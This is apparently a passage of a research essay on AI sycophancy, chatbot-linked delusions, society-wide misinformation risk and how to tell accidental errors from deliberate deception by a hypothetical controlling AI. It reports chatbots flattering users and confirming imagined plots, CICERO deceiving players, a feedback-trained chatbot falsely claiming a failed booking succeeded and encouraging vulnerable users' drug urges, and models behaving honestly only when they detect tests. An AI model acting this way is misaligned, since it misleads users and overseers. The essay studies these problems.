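Sharma and colleagues found that the moderate and severe conversations most often went wrong when Claude validated what the user already believed. False precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know, was the next most common problem, and outright invention was rare. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. In one group of severe conversations, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as signs of a plot against them, and Claude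 replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most of the moderate and severe conversations escalated as users built on each reply.

The rating for reality distortion potential describes what could happen, and a user may ignore a bad answer or ask a friend about it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, or acting on the belief. These signs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They consider this a lower limit, since many people would never report back. But they had only a handful of clear examples to check this measure against, and they could not know what the same people would have believed without Claude.

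Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training a model on these ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts.

### Experiments on attitudes

Experiments can show whether sycophancy changes people's minds by randomly assigning them to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing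 to apologise or make amends. They trusted the chatbot more and rated the quality of its answers 9% higher.

The sycophantic chatbot in the experiment was no more extreme than commercial ones. In the same paper, 11 leading models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science*. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reports that models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

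These results don't show exactly how much the flattery distorted people's judgement, because nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts. There was also no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more self-critical. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, address this second problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side. Their five studies, one lasting three weeks, found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If people start to find friends more tiring than a chatbot, they may also hear less disagreement.

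The effect extends to politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy afterwards. The researchers attribute the shift in views to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to the validation. Their explanation for the shift fits Chandra and colleagues' model, in which a chatbot can mislead users by selecting facts, without inventing any.

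### Chatbots and delusions

Delusions are much more serious than a slightly stronger opinion. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

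The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases by the time of Chandra and colleagues' paper. People have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These numbers don't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. They also don't show how often the chatbot was the cause, because someone already becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot for hours as a result, and the chatbot may then make the delusion worse.

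The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them and had a language model label each of the 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots showed some marker of sycophancy in more than 80% of theirs, attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued for over 50% longer after a message in which a chatbot seemed to claim sentience than after other messages.

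These figures describe people who were harmed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. The researchers also counted summarising the user's point as a marker of sycophancy, though helpful chatbots do this routinely. Conversations with claims of sentience may be longer because the claims keep people talking, or because people who are already absorbed steer the chatbot towards making them.

Newspapers often call these cases "AI psychosis". Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis usually involves other symptoms, such as hallucinations and disorganised thought. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) also treats "AI psychosis" as a misnomer.

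*Hallucinating with AI*, by the philosopher Lucy Osler, argues that people can hallucinate with an AI as well as receive its hallucinations. Osler starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place partly in the tools people use. If someone relies on a notebook to remember appointments, a wrong entry is an error in their memory system. A chatbot can introduce errors in the same way, but it also replies. It can accept the user's version of events, add details and make the story feel shared by two people.

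One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he was an assassin. It replied that it was impressed, and he later entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The conversation helped sustain Chail's own delusion. Osler's argument explains why checking a chatbot's replies one by one can miss the problem, since a reply that is harmless in a story can be dangerous to someone who believes the story. The argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often this happens.

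### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief fell even among people who held it deeply. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found that 127 were true and one was misleading.

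This is strong evidence against the idea that AI conversations always entrench people's beliefs. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Someone who discusses the same theory with a chatbot at home may find that it goes along with them. The two kinds of experiment are fairly consistent, since in both a chatbot changes people's minds by presenting facts, and the result depends on which facts it presents.

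### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy since at least April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and still encouraged delusions, although they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. The number experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.1, but developers have since replaced all of these models.

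Scores also depend on what a test counts as sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Fanous and colleagues (2025), who found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases when users challenged a model's answers in mathematics and medicine. But the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. In the other sycophantic cases, it gave in to a user who was correct.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training would reward harmful replies. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and used a standard reward model to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was harmful. This is better than would be expected from users' thumbs-up ratings, but it also means the reward model did little to correct the problem.

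A chatbot that contradicted everything would be as uninformative as one that agreed with everything, so making chatbots disagree more often is not enough by itself. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower change, which is to reduce the reward for agreeing with false beliefs just enough that training doesn't increase such agreement. To do this, developers need to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for beliefs about the capital of Australia but very hard for beliefs about a coworker's motives, and Sharma and colleagues found the most distortion in subjects of the second kind.

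Short tests can also miss what happens in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, argues that tests need long, realistic conversations with vulnerable users. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards. They mostly check one exchange at a time, but the conversations about imagined plots often ran to 30 exchanges or more.

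## How likely large-scale distortion is

A chatbot that confirms a user's belief in an imagined plot can badly mislead that user without changing anyone else's beliefs. Whether AI distorts a whole society's beliefs is a separate question, and the answer depends on how people define such distortion.

### Three different claims

Discussions of AI and truth often run together three claims about generated content:

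- It misleads some people.
- It lowers the average accuracy of what the public believes.
- It deprives a society of the shared facts it needs to act.

A few well-documented cases or one good experiment can show that generated content misleads some people. For instance, AI-altered pictures gave people false memories in an MIT study, and chatbots made people more confident in wrong guesses about number sequences.

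Measuring how AI affects the average accuracy of people's beliefs requires a comparison. Researchers could assign some people to use AI and others to use whatever they would have used instead, then test how accurate each group's beliefs are. They could also ask the public the same factual questions every year, although changes in the answers could have causes other than AI. A list of AI's errors, however long, can't show whether people are worse informed overall, because they also pick up errors from newspapers, friends and their own guesses.

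Averages can also hide the loss of shared facts. Suppose a survey asks 100 factual questions. On 99 of them, the share of people who answer correctly rises from 80% to 85%. On the other, which asks who won the last election, it falls from 95% to 55%. Average accuracy rises by more than four points, but the country may no longer be able to hand over power peacefully. It is more useful to measure whether political opponents still give the same answers to basic factual questions, and whether courts, election officials and health agencies can still settle a dispute.

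### A simple account of the net effect

The effect on the number of false beliefs depends on four things:

net effect = exposure × (AI's error rate − error rate of the source it replaces) × acceptance × persistence

Exposure is how often people get information from AI, acceptance is the share of errors they believe, and persistence is the share of those beliefs that last.

Suppose someone looks up 1,000 facts a year and now gets 300 of them from an AI instead of web pages. If the AI is wrong 8% of the time and the web pages were wrong 5% of the time, the switch produces nine extra wrong answers a year. If the person believes 70% of wrong answers and half of those beliefs last a year, the switch adds about three lasting false beliefs. If the web pages had been wrong 12% of the time, the person would instead have about four fewer lasting false beliefs. The difference in error rates determines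 whether the switch helps or harms, while the number of facts taken from the AI, the share of wrong answers believed and the share of those beliefs that last affect only the size of the effect.

This account assumes that people believe an AI as readily as the source it replaced, which may not be true. Suppose an AI and the web pages it replaced are both wrong 10% of the time, but people believe 80% of what the AI tells them and only 60% of what they read on the pages. Over 300 questions, they would pick up six more false beliefs from the AI than from the web pages, but also 54 more true ones. A study that counted only false beliefs would therefore be misleading.

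Most audits of AI answers measure the answers' error rate but not the error rate of what the same people would otherwise have read. They found unsupported claims in AI Overviews and major accuracy problems in one in five news answers, but they don't show how much the two error rates differ.

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, UK AISI, a British government body that studies AI risks, estimated that about 13% of eligible voters had used AI for political information around the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web themselves. Chatbots may do worse than web search on obscure facts, where models hallucinate more, and the trials can't show what happens when people rely on AI for years.

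### How much people rely on AI

AI's reach is now very large. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites company figures of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. In Pew Research Center surveys in 2026, half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The most common use was searching for information, at 42% of adults. Far fewer people use AI for news, at 10% in the Reuters Institute's survey.

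These figures leave out people who read an AI Overview without choosing to, and they count someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who asks fifty a day. They also don't show what share of a person's information comes from AI, which the net-effect account depends on.

Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the average accuracy of people's beliefs can't have changed much. Suppose the 42% of adults who search with chatbots get a fifth of their factual information that way, and the chatbots are wrong three percentage points more often than the sources they replaced. Average accuracy then falls by 0.42 × 0.2 × 3, or about a quarter of a percentage point, even if people believe everything they read. If 70% of the public's answers are normally right, two surveys would each need roughly half a million answers to reliably detect a change that small, in either direction.

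Heavier use alone would do little to change this. If 80% of adults got half their information from AI, the same gap in error rates would lower average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy would fall by ten points only if AI were wrong 25 percentage points more often than the sources it replaced. A gap that large is implausible for typical questions, though it could occur in some languages and subjects.

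### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculation treats all errors alike, but it also matters whether people make the same ones. Suppose 11 people research a yes-or-no question using independent sources, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Their majority is wrong only if at least six of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. There are 462 ways to choose six, and the chance that exactly six are wrong is 0.027%. Adding the chances for seven or more gives the chance that the majority is wrong, which is about 0.03%, or roughly one question in 3,400. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. If all 11 people instead ask the same model and believe it, the majority is wrong on one question in ten.

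Correlated errors need not lower average accuracy, since the average person is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. But they make shared facts less reliable, because when everyone holds the same false belief, no disagreement prompts anyone to check it. If errors were independent, a person with a false belief would be surrounded by others who could correct it.

Real situations fall between these two cases. People never had 11 independent sources, since newspapers copy news agencies and one another. A model also doesn't mislead everyone in the same way, because only some of its errors are the same each time.

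Suppose half of the errors are shared, so that on 5% of questions everyone gets the same wrong answer, and the other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5% of the time. Asking a thousand people instead of 11 doesn't help, because only the independent errors cancel out.

One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who learns of one can correct it for every user at once, but someone has to notice it first. If a million people receive the same wrong answer and 1% of them check it against an independent source, 10,000 people could report it. That number could fall to zero if the source has also started copying from AI.

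### What experts in AI risk expect

The most systematic statement of concern is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

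The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, affordable ones.

Two of the risks are closely related to unintended distortion. "False or misleading information" covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect information. With no new measures, it had an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, and experts gave it a 12.8% chance of being catastrophic (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). It was among the five most severe risks, and the other four scored only slightly higher, at 3.47 to 3.49.

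The other risk is "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", in which personalised AI misinformation shows people only what fits their existing beliefs. Although it was not among the five most severe risks, 21.6% of experts named it as one of their three greatest concerns, one of the most common choices. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of these two risks at 5% to 10% if practical measures are in place.

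These numbers, including the 12.8%, don't isolate the risk to shared facts, because experts could call an outcome catastrophic for any of ten kinds of harm. One was a global breakdown of truth and trust, in which people can no longer discern facts. Another was a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year.

The experts' written reasons also mix accidents with deception. One expert gave false information a high rating because of the cost of scams in Australia, and another because some governments stay in power by misleading people. Both examples involve deliberate deception, and the survey has separate categories for scams and disinformation. If many experts reasoned this way, the rating overstates the danger from unintended errors.

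Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most. Studies of long-range forecasting have found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Only 71 of the 272 participants considered themselves experts on false information. One participant doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable to it, arguing that people already follow little news and believe many false things, so the extra harm "has a ceiling".

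The survey is good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure how likely that danger is. The experts had no record of past cases to estimate from, so they couldn't work out how often a society loses its shared facts because of AI.

### Why sceptics think the fears are overblown

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), published less than a year after ChatGPT's release, makes the best-known sceptical argument, which is that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful before generative AI, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions read most of them. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in countries with more corruption.

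People also have limited time to read, and a tenfold increase in false articles wouldn't give them more. If AI can make falsehoods more appealing, it can also help journalists make reliable news more appealing. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before people read equal amounts of both. For example, if 2% of what people read is misinformation, its appeal relative to everything else has to grow 49-fold for it to make up half.

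Later evidence from elections has mostly supported those who doubted that AI would have large effects. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen and that traditional influences mattered more. Kotran quotes a Harvard report on the 2026 American midterms that, by late October, had found no standout case of a deepfake misleading a particular group of voters. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will keep reading little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

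This argument is a strong reply to the fear that large numbers of fake articles will crowd out accurate ones. It also fits the finding that AI text is more common on obscure websites than on well-connected ones. But it mainly addresses deliberate misinformation, which people tend to seek out because it suits them. Someone who asks about a drug dose wants the right answer and may still get a wrong one, so low demand for falsehood doesn't limit errors of this kind.

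Simon, Altay and Mercier considered accidental errors only briefly. They expected AI tools to mislead some inexperienced internet users, but saw no clear way for well-meaning users' mistakes to spread widely. That was reasonable in 2023, but AI Overviews and the spread of invented references have since shown that such mistakes can spread widely.

A small drop in the accuracy of reliable news can matter about as much as a large increase in misinformation. If 2% of what people read is misinformation, a 50% increase in it adds one false item per hundred read. A rise of one percentage point in the error rate of the other 98% adds almost as many, and readers have less reason to doubt them. Most people's reliance on a few mainstream sources, which sceptics point to, is reassuring only while those sources stay accurate, and a chatbot is becoming one of those sources for many people.

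Falsehoods are also unusually likely to be caught during elections, because journalists and rival campaigns watch for errors and have good reason to expose them. Few people have a similar reason to check a wrong date for a village bakery or an outdated dose for an unusual drug. The absence of a deepfake scandal in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that everyday AI answers are accurate. Simon, Altay and Mercier also caution that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong, competitive media.

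### The hope that chatbots bring people together

Other writers expect AI to improve the public's picture of the world. In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews distinguishes between technologies that drive people's views of reality apart and technologies that bring them together. The printing press drove them apart by letting readers compare texts and see the contradictions, and social media does so by giving each user a different feed. Matthews calls technologies that bring views together "epistemically converging" and includes language models among them.

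According to the Ukrainian website Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams builds on this argument. He thinks social media helped populists less through viral fake news than by exposing voters to views that the old media had kept out. He argues that language models draw people back towards evidence and expertise, which makes them a kind of "anti-social media", in the phrase Hvylya quotes. Kotran adds that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate, because their most important customers are businesses, and lawyers and bankers will pay only for answers they can rely on.

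In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea using tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* traces the answers to the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Burn-Murdoch had already used them to show that people who post on social media over-represent the radical left and right. This time, he used them as starting points to simulate how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations.

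Every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left.

Because this was a simulation, it shows which way chatbots push people's views, but not how far real people's views move or whether the change lasts. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science, and disputed the claims that social media is inherently polarising and that chatbots are inherently depolarising. The experiment on conspiracy theories gives the optimists some support, although researchers had told that chatbot to argue against the theories.

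Moderate beliefs aren't always accurate. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 90%, and three people guess 20%, 50% and 90%. A chatbot moves each of them a fifth of the way towards 50%, so they now say 26%, 50% and 82%. The gap between the highest and lowest guesses shrinks from 70 points to 56, but the average error rises slightly, from 36.7 points to 37.3. If the chatbot had moved them towards 90% instead, nobody would have become less accurate. The optimistic case therefore depends on chatbots following the evidence and not just the middle of public opinion. They probably do on well-studied questions, where the expert view is usually the best guide available. On questions of political values, there may be no correct answer to move towards.

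A chatbot might also stop bringing people's views closer together if it learns what each of them wants to hear. *AI Pandering* (2026) points out that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt to what a user has already said, so they could tailor information to the user's politics. In experiments, sycophantic chatbots have made political views more extreme. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect business incentives to encourage such tailoring and flattery. The maker of a free chatbot funded by advertising earns money by holding people's attention, as social media companies do. Kotran expects business customers to keep models accurate, but a company can sell an accurate model to law firms and a flattering one to everybody else.

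Chatbots can undo the effects of social media only if people use them instead of scrolling through a feed. So far, AI seems to be replacing search more than social media. Far more people use chatbots to search for information than to follow the news, and AI Overviews take clicks from ordinary web pages. Someone who gets careful answers about tax and medicine from a chatbot may still spend every evening on the same angry feed.

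The experts in the Delphi survey fear that AI will give each person different information, while the optimists hope it will give everyone much the same information. If the optimists are right, people will argue less over facts, but they will share the AI's mistakes as well as its knowledge, and those mistakes will do more damage because so many people hold them at once.

### How likely each claim is

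Generated content almost certainly misleads some people, since it has done so in controlled experiments, and the number affected is probably large. In Anthropic's study, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100. If the same rate applied to ChatGPT and each of its 1.2 billion weekly users had only one conversation a week, more than half a million conversations would show such signs every week. ChatGPT's true rate could be higher or lower, but it would have to be far lower for the number to be small.

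AI has probably not made the public's beliefs less accurate on average. The British trials found chatbots about as informative as web search, newer models make fewer errors, and large losses would require a much bigger gap in error rates than anyone has shown. A small improvement in accuracy is somewhat more likely than a small decline. These conclusions deserve moderate confidence at best, because the evidence comes mostly from rich countries and well-covered topics, and because people may check less and share less of what they learn as they come to rely on AI. The chance that AI will have made the public's beliefs noticeably less accurate by 2030 than they would otherwise have been can reasonably be estimated at one in five.

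Unintended errors in AI-generated content are unlikely to leave a whole society without the shared facts it needs to act. Two rounds of elections have passed without this happening, and chatbots mostly seem to make people's beliefs more alike. About one in twenty seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will happen by 2030, but this is close to guesswork because no comparable case exists. Growing doubt about genuine evidence could do more harm than false beliefs.

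A failure confined to one field, such as the treatment of a rare disease or the rules for a welfare benefit, is much more likely. Most people who look something up in that field could get the same wrong answer for months because the specialists who would normally catch the error were using the same AI models. At least one serious case by 2030 is probably more likely than not, and surveys of general knowledge would not detect it.

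## How unintended distortion differs from deception by a controlling AI

If everyone who looked up a welfare rule got the same wrong answer for months, it would be more likely that they had all relied on the same model than that someone had planned it. But a controlling AI, a hypothetical AI that shapes what people believe to gain or keep power over them, could produce the same pattern. It would mislead people on purpose, even if the company that deployed it and the people who published its output meant no harm.

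### Lying, deceiving and ignoring the truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted view is that people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can therefore turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is somewhere else lies to his guards by telling them the man is hiding in the cemetery, and the guards find him there.

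On the traditional definition, someone deceives another person by intentionally giving them a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes that she hasn't seen her ex-boyfriend, she has deceived John.

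Both definitions require beliefs and intentions, so neither covers ordinary hallucinations. Many philosophers say that a person who causes a false belief by accident has misled someone but hasn't deceived them. The definitions are also hard to apply to AI because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs and intentions.

In his 1986 essay "On Bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

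Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They distinguish this from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to.

Fisher agrees in part, but objects that something without a mind may not be able to be indifferent, or even to say anything, just as wind in the trees isn't telling anyone to hush. Fisher avoids this problem by defining a model as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. A model can also stop bullshitting in this sense. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident.

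Indifference to truth explains why a model invents birthdays and pond accidents, but not why some errors lean in one direction, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. It also doesn't describe a controlling AI, which would need to track the truth closely to know what to hide.

### A definition that needs no intentions

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) counts an AI as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game. This definition avoids the question of whether models have minds.

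The main example is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was relying on the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be largely honest, but the promise still counts as deception under this definition because England's false belief helped CICERO win.

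Park and colleagues treat confabulation, their word for hallucination, as a separate problem of inaccuracy, but they count imitation as deception, as when a model repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because the myth is common in its training text. The distinction is hard to maintain because hallucinations also come from training a model to imitate text, and Kalai and colleagues proved that such training produces them systematically. If imitating text counts as pursuing an outcome other than the truth, most hallucinations are deception too.

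A definition from biology may distinguish unintended distortion from deception better. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same title, takes its definition from signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception by animals. A harmless hoverfly has stripes like a wasp's, so birds leave it alone. The hoverfly has no plan, but the stripes persist because birds mistake it for a wasp. By the same test, a sycophantic answer is deceptive because it earns approval only if the user accepts it, while repeating the knuckle-cracking myth is not, because a model that imitates text scores just as well if nobody believes the myth.

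A definition of deception based on systematic patterns could also miss an AI that answers honestly for years and lies once, when it matters most. Nobody would see a pattern until it was too late to act on it.

### How the two cases compare

| | Unintended distortion | Controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which errors occur | Mostly those on rare facts, or where sources are poor | Those that affect the AI's power |
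| Do they serve the AI's aims? | Only by chance | Yes |
| Do they adapt to the audience? | They vary with the user's wording and stated views | They vary with what each person can check or decide |
| How does the system respond to correction? | The error usually goes once someone fixes the cause | The error may stop only where people are looking |
| Do independent sources survive? | They may shrink as a side effect | The AI has a reason to discredit or replace them |

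A controlling AI might make very few errors, so average accuracy is a poor test for deception. The AI would have no reason to get wrong when a village bakery opened, and correct answers would make people trust it more. Suppose it answers 10,000 questions, lies about the 20 that bear on its power, and answers the rest correctly. It would be 99.8% accurate, far ahead of any system in the audits of AI Overviews.

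Some of the other differences are less clear in practice than in the table. Google's overview of the Munich publisher still linked it to a dubious firm after complaints, so an accidental error can persist even after people try to correct it. In Naver's simulation, generated pages pushed their own sources out of the search results, although nobody had an interest in removing those sources. Neither a persistent error nor the loss of sources therefore proves that anyone planned the distortion.

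### One false answer, two explanations

Suppose a model failed three of 40 safety tests before its release, and its developer listed the failures on page 60 of a public report. A journalist asks the model about its safety record, and it replies that it passed all 40.

The answer could easily be a mistake. The press release said that the model had "passed our safety tests", and hundreds of articles repeated the phrase, while only one document listed the failures. A model that responds with likely text would get this wrong. But a controlling AI would give the same answer, since people who knew about the failures might restrict it. An investigator can't tell the two apart from one answer and needs more of them.

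One way to tell unintended distortion from deception is to check whether a model's errors tend to favor it. Suppose the model makes 20 false statements about its own record and 16 are flattering. If errors were equally likely to flatter or to harm, 16 or more would be flattering only 0.6% of the time. But companies publish more about their successes than their failures. If that makes 80% of innocent errors flattering, the chance of 16 or more rises to 63%. The investigator should therefore ask the same sort of questions about rival models and about unrelated products, such as kettles. If the errors about kettles are flattering just as often, the training text is probably the cause.

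An investigator could also check whether the model has the right number by asking it to write a program that calculates average failure rates for several models, including itself. If it uses three failures in the program but reports none to the journalist, ignorance can't explain the discrepancy. Park and colleagues describe early attempts at AI "lie detectors", which examine a model's internal activity for signs that it represents a sentence as true or false, regardless of its output.

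The investigator can also vary who is asking. Suppose the model answers correctly when users mention that they have the full report, and wrongly when they don't. If the investigator began with a 1% suspicion of deception and this pattern is 20 times as likely under deception as under error, Bayes' rule gives

odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 20 ≈ 0.20, or a probability of about 17%

A second, independent finding that is five times as likely under deception would raise the probability of deception to about 50%. But the investigator has to word the questions carefully, because a user who mentions the report may also include details that prompt the model to give the right answer.

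A clean result would be less informative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a deceptive AI recognised the test 90% of the time and answered honestly whenever it did, a pass would lower the investigator's estimate of the chance of deception only from 1% to 0.9%.

Then suppose that models from three other companies also produce the claim that this model passed all 40 tests. They probably learned it from the same press release. Models can share an error this way without any contact, even though it might look as if they were protecting one another.

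To rule out the influence of shared text, such as a press release, researchers could invent an AI system that no public document mentions, write a private report on its failures and give each model a copy. If all the models still described a clean record, shared text wouldn't be the reason. They might just have a general habit of giving good news, so the researchers would also need to give them a private report on the faults of an invented kettle. If the models reported the kettle's faults but hid the AI's, their behavior would be much harder to explain as unintended.

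### When training rewards manipulation

Some systems could fall between accident and plan, because training can reward a model for misleading people even if nobody wants it to.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what users like, or by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. For example, if angry readers click almost only on angry articles, making more readers angry improves the predictions.

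Such an incentive can exist without having any effect. In one of the researchers' tests, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best honest prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round. If each number has a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but reduces the first number's error to 0, so the total falls to about 1.25.

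Programs did not learn this trick under ordinary training, which reduces the error in each round separately. The researchers then kept the task and scoring the same but added a method that trains several copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of these programs learned the trick, because copies that happened to use it had lower errors later and so were kept. In a simulated news service, programs trained with this method changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than those trained the ordinary way.

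The simulation was designed so that recommendations would change users, so it can't show how much real recommenders do this. It does show that a routine choice of training method can bring out an incentive nobody had noticed. A chatbot company that tries several versions and keeps the one whose users return most often makes a similar selection. Krueger and colleagues also tested moving the copies between separate environments so that none benefits from its own influence. This remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

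Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all.

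In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to recognise those users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged their urges and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Someone who checked 100 random conversations would find two with such users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

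Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Adding safety training improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

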